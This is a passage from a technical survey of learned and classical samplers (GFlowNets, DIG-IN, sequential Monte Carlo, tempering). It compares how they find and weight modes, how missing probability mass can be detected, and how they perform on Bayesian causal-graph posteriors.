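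ACE matched the target more closely than Adaptive Teachers on a 16-by-16 grid and on a target made of two rings. On the rings, a generator that explored only through random steps kept sampling the nearer region and under-represented the more distant one. ACE also searched for antimicrobial peptides among about 10^13 short chains of amino acids. Counting only distinct sequences that a trained classifier rated at least 95% likely to be active, ACE found roughly ten times as many as its competitors. Nobody knows how many such sequences exist, so this result doesn't show what fraction of them ACE found.

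*Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (Chen, Drapeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method, which gives the forward and backward steps unequal weight early in training. The method finds up to ten times as many modes, but it has to return to equal weights because otherwise the generator may not match the target.

### A population that divides the space

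Younis and colleagues train a population of generators together with a classifier that divides the space among them. For each object, the classifier gives every generator a share, and the shares add up to 1. Each generator trains on the original score multiplied by its share. To draw a sample from the mixture, the program picks a generator with probability proportional to its fitted constant, then samples from that generator.

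If the classifier assigns B to one generator and all other theories to another, the generators' constants are 0.004 and 0.006, and the mixture produces B with the correct probability, 0.4. The proof that this always works assumes that each generator has matched its own part of the target. If the generator assigned to B never samples B, its constant stays near zero and the mixture leaves B out.

The classifier learns to predict which generator produced each sample. When one generator happens to visit a region more often than the others, the classifier raises that generator's share of the score there and lowers the others', which strengthens the specialisation. In a variant with exchange, each generator also sends up to 128 of its 1,024 new paths per step to generators that are more suitable according to the classifier.

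Younis and colleagues tested both versions on six ten-dimensional HyperGrid landscapes. The original landscape has ten positions per dimension, and the other five have 16. Each of those five contains about 1.1 × 10^12 points.

| Landscape | Where the high scores are | Clues to other modes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | In narrow bands near the corners | The same band in every coordinate |
| Cosine | At regularly spaced peaks | The spacing |
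| Sparse | At 1,023 isolated points, whose coordinates are all 1 or 14 | Almost none from neighbouring points |
| Bitwise XOR | Where the coordinates, written in binary, pass parity checks | One parity rule that covers all modes |
| Multiplicative coprime | Where the coordinates have only certain small prime factors, with stricter rules for higher scores | Simpler rules that hold near the start |
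| Conditional multiscale | Where each digit of a coordinate obeys a rule set by the coarser digits | The coarse digits, which the generator must learn first |

Every population had the same total budget of 262 million paths, so each generator received 128,000 updates in a population of two but only 4,000 in a population of 64. The experiment therefore tests how best to use a fixed number of score evaluations, and larger populations start at a disadvantage.

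The mixtures generally found more modes as the population grew, especially with exchange. Independent generators found fewer because they kept rediscovering the same modes. Identical copies that averaged their gradients, which amounts to training one generator on larger batches, also found fewer. On the XOR and multiscale landscapes, both alternatives lost up to 90% of their coverage, while the mixture with exchange maintained its coverage.

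On the sparse landscape, no method gained from a larger population. Younis and colleagues explain that dividing the space does not help there because it is hard to reach any mode at all. Blind search would need about a billion queries on average to hit the first of the 1,023 points, four times the whole budget. Only an evolutionary method found every sparse mode, in populations of up to eight. It trains a single generator on the best objects found by networks with randomly altered weights. One such alteration makes a network almost deterministic, so 1,024 samples contain only two distinct objects. This wastes most of the samples, but it may also carry some paths much farther in one direction than ordinary sampling would.

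The advantage of a mixture also depends on the loss. With subtrajectory balance, which applies the balance condition to parts of a path as well as the whole, independent generators found 91 million XOR modes in a population of two and 82 million in a population of 64. All four methods were then within 7% of each other. With detailed balance, the mixture with exchange found the fewest XOR modes. Part of the mixture's success in the main experiment therefore came from a weakness of trajectory balance that other losses do not share.

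Younis and colleagues also tried a task based on plant breeding. The generator designs a genotype by switching 20 gene positions on or off. The goal is to switch on exactly one position in each of ten pairs, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 optima. A penalty taken from a real genetic map of wheat is larger for some positions than for others. With 64 generators and the same budget, the mixture with exchange found 39% of the optima, independent generators 31%, and copies with averaged gradients 20%. Without exchange, the mixture only matched the independent generators.

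Twenty on-off positions allow only about 1.05 million genotypes, so a program that scored each one once would find every optimum with 0.4% of the budget. The comparison ranks the learned methods, but this exhaustive search would beat all of them. Missing some optima may not be an error, because the penalties differ and a correct generator would produce the heavily penalised optima very rarely.

### Modes visited and modes sampled in proportion

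The mode counts in these experiments mostly measure whether any generator reached a mode at any point in training, so a generator that produces a mode far too rarely is still counted as having found it.

A sampler can find more modes without getting closer to the target distribution. The four-dimensional grid has 1,296 modes according to the scoring formula, and they hold about 95% of the probability. Training with the Teacher found 247 of them, about fifteen times as many as on-policy training, but the distance to the target hardly changed. On a smaller grid of 128 by 128, replaying high-scoring objects found all 676 modes, while on-policy training found 645 on average, but the distance to the target was twice as large with replay.

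When modes are high-scoring objects that hold little probability, a generator can miss many of them and still cover nearly all of the probability. On the original landscape used by Younis and colleagues, a generator could drop all 1,024 modes and have a missing mass of only about 0.00002. A perfect generator would visit about 1,017 of them in 262 million samples, so a low count shows that something is wrong, but it is a poor measure of how much probability is missing. The XOR landscape can have as many as 69 billion modes. No method could visit more than 0.4% of them in that many samples, so the more important test there is whether the generator has learned the parity rule.

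Younis and colleagues checked the proportions separately for one mixture of four generators. They used a smaller version of the original landscape, with seven positions per dimension and 1,024 modes that together hold 0.74% of the probability, and drew a million samples from each generator. The generators covered different subsets of the modes, and their KL divergences from the target over the modes were between 0.008 and 0.011. A sampler that put the same total probability on only a quarter of the modes would have a divergence of about 0.010. The mixture's divergence was 0.00015, little more than the 0.00013 that random variation alone would produce in four million samples. The mixture therefore sampled these modes in the right proportions, though on a landscape with a simple, regular pattern.

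### Do learned samplers find the modes themselves?

A HyperGrid generator receives only the score of the point where it stops. In continuous problems, many successful learned samplers also use the gradient of the log-score in their networks or train on samples from a classical algorithm. Researchers disagree about how much of these samplers' search for modes is due to learning.

In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) describe the case for scepticism about learned samplers. Recent tests suggest that these samplers often succeed on targets with several modes only when the network receives the target's gradient directly, and that they can collapse badly without it. The gradient moves samples towards nearby modes even before the network has learned anything. It also has to be recalculated at every step of every path, which takes a lot of computation. Another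 method can locate the modes in advance, so that the sampler starts from a distribution fitted to them, but then the sampler has not found the modes itself.

Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, tested samplers without gradients and combined them with sequential Monte Carlo, a classical method that moves a population of candidates through a series of distributions, from an easy one to the target. At intermediate steps, it weights the candidates, copies those with high weights and discards those with low ones. In the combined method, the learned sampler proposes the moves and a second network supplies the intermediate distributions. The learned sampler then trains on the resulting samples and makes better proposals in the next round. It also trains on stored samples from the past, drawn according to their importance weights.

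The table gives the distance between each method's samples and the target, so lower is better. For the learned methods, the samples come from the trained network without sequential Monte Carlo.

| Method, without gradients | 40 Gaussians, 2 dimensions | 40 Gaussians, 5 dimensions | Manywell, 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Monte Carlo only | 41 | 1,788 | 29.1 |
| Learned sampler, on-policy | 607 | 3,110 | 29.6 |
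| Learned sampler with weighted replay | 6.5 | 2,814 | 23.0 |
| Learned sampler with sequential Monte Carlo | 40 | 331 | 21.9 |
| Learned sampler with both | 6.5 | 83 | 23.0 |

On-policy training failed on all three targets. Replaying the sampler's own weighted samples fixed this in two dimensions. In five dimensions, replay alone barely helped, and the large improvement came from adding sequential Monte Carlo. Sequential Monte Carlo also did poorly there by itself, so the combination found modes that neither part found alone. However, the combined method's lower bound on log Z in five dimensions was worse, at −11.5 compared with −5.2 for on-policy training, which suggests that more of its samples landed in regions of low probability.

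When Choi and colleagues allowed gradients, on-policy training looked stronger. On 40 Gaussians in 50 dimensions, its distance was about 3,900, close to the combined method's 3,600 and far below the 24,200 of the better purely classical method. Gradients had apparently made much of the search unnecessary. On a mixture of heavy-tailed distributions in 50 dimensions, however, the same classical method did best, at about 1,480 compared with 2,020 for the combined method.

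Kim and colleagues provide contrary evidence, because their Teacher uses neither gradients nor a Markov chain. On a target of 25 Gaussians, the on-policy sampler's estimate of Z was about 36% of the true value, which is what a sampler confined to nine of the 25 modes would give. Sequential Monte Carlo's estimate was 57% of the true value and the Teacher's was 99.5%. That target has only two dimensions, so a simple grid search would also solve it, and the result on the 32-dimensional Manywell target is more informative. There the Teacher's estimate of log Z was off by 0.02, compared with 0.29 for a strong nested-sampling method and about 15 for sequential Monte Carlo. Manywell repeats the same pair of wells 16 times, which gives it 2^16 modes but also a pattern that a network can learn. A learned sampler can therefore find many modes without gradients or a Markov chain when the modes share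 a pattern.

### Fixed-point samplers on lattices and molecules

Discrete objects have no gradient, but a program can score every object that differs from a given one in a single place. He, Blessing and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Neural Samplers on Discrete Spaces*, use these scores to train a generator called DIG-IN, which fills in the sites of a lattice one at a time in random order. Training repeats the following steps:

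1. The current generator produces complete lattices.
2. The program hides some of the sites in each lattice.
3. For each hidden site, it scores the complete lattice with every possible value at that site and converts the scores into probabilities. Z cancels in this step.
4. The network learns to predict those probabilities from the sites that remain visible.

The program also weights each lattice by its score divided by the generator's probability of producing it. It raises these weights to a power ν between 0 and 1 to stop a few lattices from dominating. This procedure doesn't change a generator that already matches the target, which is why He and colleagues call it a fixed-point method.

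One test of DIG-IN used the Ising model, a grid of sites that each point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours. At low temperatures nearly all the sites point the same way, so the target has two equal modes, mostly up and mostly down. On a 25 by 25 grid, two earlier learned samplers put all their samples in one mode in every run. Their error in log Z was 0.693, or log 2, as expected from a sampler that covers exactly half of the probability. DIG-IN divided its samples between the modes with an error of 0.014, and its error in log Z was 0.00075. On a similar model with three modes, one of the earlier samplers again covered only one mode, while DIG-IN covered all three.

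This tests whether a generator keeps modes more than whether it finds them. An untrained generator that sets each site at random produces lattices with slightly more up sites about as often as lattices with slightly more down sites, so both modes are reachable from the start. A harder test added an external field that favours one mode. A single DIG-IN generator, trained over a range of temperatures and field strengths on lattices of up to 2,500 sites, still gave the modes roughly the right weights. The range of temperatures may have helped, since the easier, high-temperature targets have no separate modes.

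The convergence proof does not guarantee that the generator will find distant modes in practice. With full importance weights, ν = 1, one update reaches the target from any starting generator that gives every object nonzero probability. This result assumes infinitely many samples, and a finite batch may contain none from a rare mode. With ν below 1 and sites filled in random order, the proof requires 2D(1 − ν) < 1, where D is the number of sites. For 625 sites, ν must exceed 0.9992, so the proof covers only very slight softening of the weights.

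*Bridge Matching Sampler* (Blessing, Richter and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for continuous targets. It also trains on its own samples, and it uses the target's gradient at the points where the sampling paths end. It avoids importance weights and limits the size of each update to reduce mode collapse. Blessing and colleagues report that it preserves mode diversity on large molecular problems. They also note that some earlier methods of this kind, which start every path from a single point, need enough random noise to guarantee exploration at the beginning. The sampler can use the gradient to improve a sample, but only near places that some path has already reached.

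### Tempered chains and the cost of a fair comparison

The strongest classical alternatives use tempering, which runs Markov chains on flattened versions of the target, like those used in annealing, as well as on the target itself. Chen and colleagues point out that flattening can also distort the balance between modes. For example, if two well-separated Gaussians in 20 dimensions each hold half of the probability and one is twice as wide as the other, raising the density to the power 0.5 reduces the narrow one's share to about 0.1%. A chain on the flattened target then almost never visits the narrow mode, and no choice of temperatures removes the problem in high dimensions.

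Adding noise, as in the method of Vacher and colleagues, blurs the modes together without changing each mode's share of the probability. Chen and colleagues train a network to remove the noise step by step, and use it to propose moves in a Markov chain. Each proposal adds noise to the current point and then follows the learned path to remove it. A Metropolis–Hastings step accepts or rejects the whole path, so the chain has the correct long-run distribution even if the network is inaccurate. On several Bayesian posteriors, this method explored more widely and estimated the modes' weights better than tempering-based MCMC. It also outperformed learned samplers without the Metropolis–Hastings correction, which sometimes gave isolated modes the wrong weights. Even with the correction, the chain may take an impractically long time to visit a mode that the learned path almost never reaches.

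A fair comparison between learned and classical samplers would give both the same number of score or gradient evaluations, including those used in training. When the network uses the target's gradient at every step, one training path of 100 steps uses as many gradient evaluations as 100 steps of a simple gradient-following chain. DIG-IN has to score every single-site change. For a small peptide described by 60 coordinates with 64 possible values each, that takes 60 × 64 = 3,840 energy evaluations per training sample, enough for thousands of steps of a tempered chain. For a causal graph on 10 variables, the same approach would score about 90 neighbouring graphs, with fewer full calculations if the score is a sum of one term per variable.

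In the grid and lattice experiments, Younis and colleagues give every population the same number of paths, and He and colleagues give every sampler the same number of network updates. Both compare only learned samplers, so they do not show whether a tempered chain with the same number of score evaluations would have found more modes or fewer. That comparison would not account for how little computation a trained generator needs to draw further samples.

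## Whether missing modes can be detected

Without a list of the modes in a posterior over real theories, researchers usually judge a trained generator by a few standard metrics computed from its own samples. These metrics describe only the theories the generator already produces, so detecting a missed mode requires information from another source, such as a separate search.

### Diagnostics from the generator's own samples

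Each sampled theory has an importance weight, which is its score divided by the probability q that the generator produces it. A perfect generator has q = score / Z, so every weight equals Z. Three common diagnostics summarise the weights of n samples:

effective sample size (ESS) = (sum of weights)² / (n × sum of squared weights)

evidence lower bound (ELBO) = average of log(weight)

estimate of Z = average of the weights

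The ESS is 1 when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1/n when one sample has nearly all the weight. The expected ELBO is log Z minus the reverse KL, so it never exceeds log Z. For a GFlowNet, q is a sum over many paths, so one usually computes the weight of a single path, as score × P_B / P_F.

For the generator that never produces B, every weight is 0.006, so the ESS is at its maximum of 1. Its ELBO (−5.12) and its estimate of Z (0.006) are too low, but nothing in its samples shows this. *MDNS* (2025) gives a simpler example, in which the target has two equally likely points and the sampler always returns the same one, again with an ESS of 1.

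Suppose the generator produces B once in a million samples. With unlimited samples its ESS would be 0.000006, but almost every batch of 1,000 samples contains no B and gives an ESS of 1. When B appears, it has a weight of 4,000, so the batch's ESS drops to 0.001 and its estimate of Z jumps to 4. An engineer could easily mistake this for a numerical fault.

The ESS can be high even if the generator is only approximately right on the part of the target it covers. Xu proves that if its probabilities there are right to within a factor of e^δ, the ESS is at least e^(−4δ), however much of the target is missing. For errors of up to 5%, this lower bound is about 0.82.

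Xu tested this on a mixture of eight Gaussians in 16 dimensions. A sampler that exactly reproduced one of the Gaussians had an ESS of about 0.99 while missing 87% of the probability. Normalizing flows trained with the reverse KL covered two of the eight and missed 78–87% of the probability, with an ESS between 0.91 and 0.97. The ESS does fall when a sampler spreads its samples into low-scoring regions, so an engineer who picks the run with the highest ESS may pick a collapsed one.

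### Modes never entered and modes given the wrong share

Xu splits the missing mass into two parts. Here p and q are the shares of probability that the target and the generator give to a whole mode:

missing mass = (sum of p over modes with q = 0) + (sum of p − q over modes with 0 < q < p)

The first part comes from modes the generator never enters, and the second from modes it enters too rarely. If the generator never produces B, the two parts are 0.4 and 0. If B makes up one sample in a hundred, the parts are 0 and 0.39. Wrong shares are also common in classical sampling, where, according to *General-purpose post-sampling reweighting method for multimodal target measures* (2026), simulations often sample many modes well locally but get their relative weights wrong.

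The estimate of Z responds only to modes never entered. If S is the set of theories the generator can produce, then

expected weight = sum over S of q × (score / q) = sum over S of score = Z × (1 − mass of modes never entered)

Anyone who knows Z can therefore calculate the missing 0.4 of the posterior as 1 − 0.006 / 0.01. But the average weight doesn't depend on how q divides its samples within S, because q cancels. For example, if B makes up 1% of the samples, its weight is 0.004 / 0.01 = 0.4 and the other weights are 0.006 / 0.99, or about 0.00606. The average over all samples is then 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × (0.006 / 0.99) = 0.01, which is exactly Z.

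The table gives the values that each diagnostic approaches as the number of samples grows.

| Probability of B | Missing mass | ESS | ELBO | Estimate of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 | −5.12 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.06 | −5.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −4.70 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 (correct) | 0 | 1 | −4.61 | 0.01 |

The ESS drops when B has the wrong share but is perfect when B is absent. The estimate of Z is correct when B has the wrong share but too low when B is absent. The ELBO is below log Z in both cases, so someone who knew log Z could detect either problem. A GFlowNet trained on-policy gives the same information, because its squared loss is minimised when its learned log Z equals the ELBO. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) compares the learned log Z with the true value on small problems.

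On real problems, the reference value of Z has to come from another sampler, usually sequential Monte Carlo. If that sampler also misses B, it returns 0.006 as well, so the two estimates agree and B goes undetected. Xu built twelve samplers that reached every mode, though most gave the modes the wrong shares of the probability. They misplaced up to 64% of it, yet the comparison with sequential Monte Carlo gave a missing mass of zero for all twelve. Three further samplers left out modes holding 10.4% of the probability. Sequential Monte Carlo underestimated Z, so the comparison gave a missing mass of only about 6% for these three.

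Both problems can arise in the same kind of network. Xu trained a sampler that turns noise into samples through many small learned steps, on a target with 32 modes. It reached only one mode and missed 57% of the probability. With a different limit on the size of the gradients inside the network, it reached all 32 modes but still missed 56%, entirely because it divided its samples among them in the wrong proportions. The second result comes from only two runs, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

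### Tests with a known answer

Samples from the target would make missed modes easy to detect. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) recommends an evidence upper bound, which averages the log weight over samples from the target instead of the generator. It equals log Z plus the forward KL. For a perfect generator, the upper and lower bounds are both −4.61. For the generator that produces B once in a million samples, the upper bound rises to 0.25 and the lower bound falls to −5.12.

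The ESS can also be computed from target samples. Its exact value is still 0.000006, but two in five target samples are B, so ten are almost always enough to reveal the problem. Blessing and colleagues add a measure called entropic mode coverage, which requires a list of the modes. It is 0 if all the generator's samples fall in one mode and 1 if they spread evenly over all the modes. Of the 12 targets in their benchmark, only five come with samples and only four with such a list, and the targets based on credit and cancer data have neither.

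Grenioux and colleagues propose a simpler test of whether a sampler gives each mode the right share. Their target has two Gaussians with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and they gradually increase the number of dimensions and the distance between the Gaussians. For each setting, they estimate the larger weight 48 times from 8,192 samples.

Local Markov chains stayed in the mode where they started, so all 48 estimates agreed but were wrong. Grenioux and colleagues warn against treating such agreement as a good sign. Normalizing flows trained with the reverse KL collapsed unless the modes nearly touched and the dimension was low. Sequential Monte Carlo and tempered chains did well until the distance between modes and the dimension grew together. A method that follows a noise-removal path without training a network did best in high dimensions, perhaps because adding noise preserves each mode's share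 of the probability. However, Grenioux and colleagues tuned every method using samples from the target, which are not available for a real posterior.

*Sampling from multi-modal distributions on Riemannian manifolds with training-free stochastic interpolants* (2026) uses the same test on curved spaces and gives every sampler the same number of target evaluations. These tests show which methods tend to fail, but they cannot show whether a particular run on a new posterior has missed a mode.

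### A separate search for modes

Xu's check looks for modes without using the generator, then counts how many of the generator's samples fall near each one. It has three steps:

1. An optimiser starts from many random points and follows the gradient of the log-score uphill. A second stage uses the curvature to settle on the exact peak, and the program merges duplicates.
2. The program estimates how much probability each peak holds from its height and width. If A is the matrix of curvatures at the peak and d is the number of dimensions, then mass ≈ score at the peak × √((2π)^d / det A).
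3. The program draws samples from the generator, assigns each to the nearest peak and compares the generator's shares with the estimated ones.

Suppose a search in two dimensions finds two peaks, the second half as high as the first but twice as wide in each direction. The second peak then holds 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2 times as much probability as the first, so the correct shares are 1/3 and 2/3. If only 5% of the generator's samples fall near the second peak, the missing mass is 2/3 − 0.05 ≈ 0.617. The calculation doesn't use Z or importance weights, so it works for both kinds of missing mass and for samplers that provide no formula for q.

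The mass formula is exact only for Gaussian peaks, but if it is wrong by the same factor for every peak, the factor cancels when the program computes the shares.

Xu tested the check on three 16-dimensional targets. Many-Well here has 32 modes, and its rotated version stretches and turns the space so that the modes no longer line up with the axes. The table compares the check with the best sequential Monte Carlo run. "Cost" is compute as a percentage of the compute used to train the sampler, and "error" is the average error in the estimated missing mass.

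| Target | Cost of check | Error | Cost of sequential Monte Carlo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Gaussians | 2.7% | 0.018 | 70.5% | 0.015 |
| Eight Gaussians, longer search | 10.4% | 0.0001 | 70.5% | 0.015 |
| Many-Well | 2.7% | 0.0014 | 282% | 0.008 |
| Rotated Many-Well | 2.7% | 0.0008 | 282% | 0.11 |

Parallel tempering, in which tempered chains swap states, is a stronger alternative because it estimates the modes' shares directly. On Many-Well it matched the true missing mass to four decimal places, but used about 16 times as much computation as the check. The check takes longer as dimensions are added because there are more curvatures to compute. In 128 dimensions it took 19% of the training time, and Xu estimates that in about 700 dimensions it would take as long as training.

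### When the search is incomplete

If the search finds only peak A, the program assigns every sample to A. Both the target and the generator then appear to have 100% of their probability there, so the estimated missing mass is zero. An incomplete search can also make the estimate too high, when the program counts samples from an undiscovered mode towards a discovered one.

Xu therefore adds a test of the search itself, comparing the results of all the restarts with those of a quarter of them. The estimate passes if the larger search finds less than 10% more probability and less than 10% more peaks, and if peaks reached by only one restart hold less than 5% of the probability found. Xu chose these thresholds by judgement and did not calibrate them on separate targets.

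The test cleared 16 of 60 runs, and in 15 of these the estimated missing mass was within 0.01 of the true value. This is weaker evidence for the test than it appears, because 13 of the 16 runs used the largest search, with 1,024 restarts, which was accurate whether or not the test cleared it. The test cleared only three runs with smaller searches, and one of their estimates was not within 0.01. It also rejected many good estimates, including all five from the 256-restart search on the rotated target.

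A small estimate of missing mass may be due to random errors in the shares, which add up instead of cancelling. For a perfect sampler of the eight Gaussians, the check gave a missing mass of 0.098 with 256 restarts and 0.006 with 1,024.

Passing the test does not prove that the search found every mode, since no finite set of queries can prove that. The full search and the quarter-size one can both miss a mode that attracts fewer than about one restart in R, so the results look stable. In one run, both searches found the same four of the eight Gaussians, and the estimate was off by 0.29.

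The cluster of 13 atoms exposed two further problems. The first was that the mass formula breaks down, because moving or turning the whole cluster leaves its energy unchanged and six of the curvatures are therefore zero. Xu fixed this with a standard correction from chemistry. The second was that the search was unreliable at high temperature, where the important modes are broad and the optimiser seldom finds them. At low temperature only one mode was important, so there were no other important modes to miss. Xu found no temperature at which the cluster had several important modes and the search found them reliably.

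### What a theory seen once can say about unseen ones

The requirement on peaks reached by only one restart comes from the Good–Turing estimate, a method from the 1950s for estimating the probability of things not yet observed:

unseen probability ≈ (number of distinct items seen exactly once) / (number of samples)

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the Good–Turing estimator by removing each sample in turn and checking whether the same item appears among the rest. If it does not, that sample would have been new had it been drawn last. The fraction of samples for which this is true estimates the chance that the next sample will be new.

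The estimate applies to whatever process produced the samples. If they came from the posterior, it would estimate the total posterior probability of the unseen theories, which is what one wants to know. When they come from a generator, it estimates the probability that the generator assigns to theories it has not yet produced. Suppose 1,000 of the generator's samples contain 30 theories that appear only once. About 3% of its future samples will then be theories not among those 1,000, but that 3% does not include B if the generator never produces it.

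The same limit applies to a search. If 12 of 1,000 restarts each lead to a peak that no other restart reaches, the next restart has about a 1.2% chance of finding a new peak. That figure doesn't measure how much of the posterior the new peak would hold, which could be 40%. Xu weights the peaks by their estimated mass instead of counting them, which shows how much of the known probability lies in peaks that only one restart reached, but the calculation still leaves out the mass of undiscovered peaks.

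Good–Turing also assumes that the samples are independent. Pananjady and colleagues show that it can fail badly on a Markov chain that rarely moves. Suppose a chain has a million equally probable states, and at each step it stays put with probability 0.99 and otherwise jumps to a random state. After 1,000 steps it has visited about ten states and missed more than 99.99% of the probability. Nearly every visited state appears many times in a row, so the expected Good–Turing estimate of the missed probability is below 1%.

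Their correction compares each sample only with samples far enough away in the chain to be nearly independent. Its error shrinks as the run gets longer relative to the chain's mixing time, which is the number of steps until the chain's state is nearly independent of its starting point. For a chain stuck near theory A, the mixing time is longer than the run, so the correction does not help.

### Discrete theories

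Xu's check does not apply to causal graphs or programs, because a posterior over them has no gradients or curvatures. A search can still move from each theory to a higher-scoring neighbour, and it can add up the scores of the theories in a mode instead of using a formula for the mode's width. But a mode may contain far too many theories to list.

George and McCulloch, in *Approaches for Bayesian Variable Selection*, use this approach for a smaller kind of theory, a choice of which variables to include in a regression. With 20 candidate variables there are about a million theories, and a 1990s workstation scored them all in about five minutes. They considered this feasible up to about 25 variables. For larger problems, they use two Markov chain runs. The first collects a set of theories, and the second measures how often the chain visits that set:

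Z ≈ (total score of the set) / (fraction of the second run spent in the set)

Dividing the total score of all visited theories by this Z gives an estimate of the total visited probability, which George and McCulloch suggest as a guide to when to stop. In the running example, with only theory A in the set, a chain that mixes well spends 40% of its time at A, so Z ≈ 0.004 / 0.4 = 0.01. A chain that never reaches B spends 67% of its time at A, so Z ≈ 0.006. Once that chain has visited every theory except B, its estimated total visited probability is 0.006 / 0.006, or 100%.

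Another test compares the generator's probabilities with the scores on small groups of theories. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) calls its version flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS). For each group, FCS rescales the scores and the generator's probabilities so that each set adds up to 1, which cancels Z, then measures the total variation distance between them. For the pair A and B, the rescaled scores are 0.5 each, while the rescaled probabilities of a generator that almost never produces B are nearly 1 and 0. The distance is therefore about 0.5 for that pair, but zero for any group without B.

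If every group has some chance of being selected, FCS is zero only for a correct generator. In practice, da Silva and colleagues form the groups from batches of sampled paths. If the generator draws these batches itself and produces B once in a million samples, almost no batch of 1,000 contains B. The average FCS is then below 0.001, although the true distance is 0.4.

On problems small enough to check exactly, FCS had a rank correlation with the true distance of 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and it was up to a thousand times faster to compute. *Signal from Structure* (2026) uses FCS in place of the true distance on graph problems. But the proven upper bound on the gap between the two grows with the number of objects divided by the group size. For 10^18 causal graphs and groups of 1,000, the multiplier is 5 × 10^14, which makes the bound almost uninformative.

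FCS still improves on some common alternatives. One is an "accuracy" measure that divides the average score of the generator's samples by the average expected under the target, and counts anything above 1 as 1. If the theories other than A and B each have tiny scores, a generator that produces only A gets perfect accuracy while missing 60% of the posterior. In tests by Da Silva and colleagues, two GFlowNet variants that provably learn the wrong distribution always had an accuracy of 100%, while trajectory balance, which learned the right one, had between 81% and 97%. The flawed variants also found more high-scoring objects during training.

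Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, give a certificate based on the trajectory balance loss. It uses m paths to theories drawn from the target and n paths drawn by the generator. If the loss on every path is at most c², then with confidence 1 − 2α,

total variation distance ≤ e^(2c) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n

With 1,000 paths of each kind and c = 0.05, the distance is at most 0.11 with 95% confidence. The formula does not include the number of possible theories, so the certificate could in principle cover very large spaces.

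The obstacle is again the need for samples from the target. On an RNA design problem with 268 million possible sequences, Lei and colleagues instead used samples from the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences found during training, so the certificate covers only the distribution over that list. They note that it extends to the whole target if the list holds nearly all of the total score and the fitted constant is close to the list's total. If the list contains every theory except B, the generator that never produces B has zero loss on the list and a constant equal to the list's total, so it passes every part of the test that can be checked without knowing about B.

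## Tests on posteriors over causal graphs and other theories

For up to about five variables, a computer can list every causal graph and calculate its exact posterior probability, so researchers can measure how much of the posterior a generator has missed. For larger graphs they usually rely on partial comparisons, some of which give good results even when the generator has missed most of the posterior. Language models can also generate theories in words or code, but there is no complete list of those theories.

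### Graphs that the data cannot tell apart

*Bayesian structure learning* means inferring a posterior over causal graphs from a table of data. In each graph, a variable depends directly only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The graph leaves open how strong these dependences are, so its likelihood is an average over the possible strengths, called parameters:

likelihood of a graph = average over parameters of P(data | graph, parameters)

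The average weights each set of parameters by its prior probability. An unnecessary arrow usually lowers the likelihood, because most of the parameter values it adds fit the data badly.

Suppose variables A and C are correlated but become independent once B is known. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply this pattern. The graph A → B ← C implies the opposite, that A and C are independent until B is known. In this graph B is a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from two unconnected variables. As Deleu explains, two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. Such graphs form a *Markov equivalence class*.

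The standard scoring formulas give every graph in a class the same likelihood, so more passive data cannot distinguish them, as with the two barometer theories. A class can be large. For example, five variables allow 120 graphs that connect every pair, one for each ordering of the variables, and these are all equivalent because none has a collider with unconnected parents.

Equivalence also makes one kind of missed theory easy to detect. Given one graph from the generator, a program can list the other members of its equivalence class and estimate how often the generator produces each. If the generator almost never produces some of them, it has missed theories that score as well as the first. This check needs no search, but it covers only the classes the generator has already reached.

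### Learning from neighbouring graphs

Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, introduced DAG-GFlowNet, which builds a causal graph one arrow at a time. Since every partly built graph is itself a valid theory, the loss can compare two neighbouring graphs, G and G′, where G′ has one more arrow:

score(G′) × P_B(G | G′) × P(stop | G) = score(G) × P(G → G′) × P(stop | G′)

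P(stop | G) is the probability that the generator stops at G, and P(G → G′) is the probability that it adds the arrow. The equation depends only on the ratio of the two scores, so Z does not appear. A new arrow changes only one variable's term in the log-score, so the ratio takes little computation.

Suppose there are two variables, and the graph with no arrow scores 1 while each one-arrow graph scores 4. The generator must stop after one arrow, because adding the other would close a loop. The condition makes adding each arrow four times as probable as stopping, which gives the correct probabilities of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. If training never tries one of the arrows, the condition on the other still holds with probabilities of 1/5 for no arrow, 4/5 for the arrow it tries and 0 for the one it doesn't. Comparing neighbouring graphs therefore does not prevent the generator from missing a theory that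 training never visits.

Deleu found another failure that is specific to this loss. The two stopping probabilities can shrink towards zero together, and the generator then keeps adding arrows until no more fit, whatever the scores. To prevent this, training computes P(stop | G′) with an older copy of the network that it updates only occasionally. For exploration, training begins with entirely random steps and gradually relies more on the generator, but keeps a small share of random steps throughout. It also replays steps from a store.

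### Every graph on five variables

Deleu and colleagues drew 100 observations from each of 20 random linear models with five variables. For each model, they scored all 29,281 possible graphs and compared the exact posterior with the trained generator. They compared the probabilities of three kinds of feature: an arrow from one variable to another, a directed path between them, and membership of a variable's *Markov blanket*, the set of variables that together make all others irrelevant to predicting it. The generator's probabilities correlated strongly with the exact ones for all three.

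Agreement on arrow probabilities alone would be weak evidence that a generator has found every mode. Suppose the posterior gives each of the three equivalent graphs on A, B and C a probability of 1/3. The arrow A → B then has probability 1/3, and B → C has probability 2/3. A generator that produces A ← B → C two thirds of the time and the collider graph A → B ← C one third of the time matches both probabilities, but it never produces either chain, so its missing mass is 2/3. Comparing path probabilities would reveal the problem, because the exact posterior gives a directed path from A to C a probability of 1/3 and this generator never produces one.

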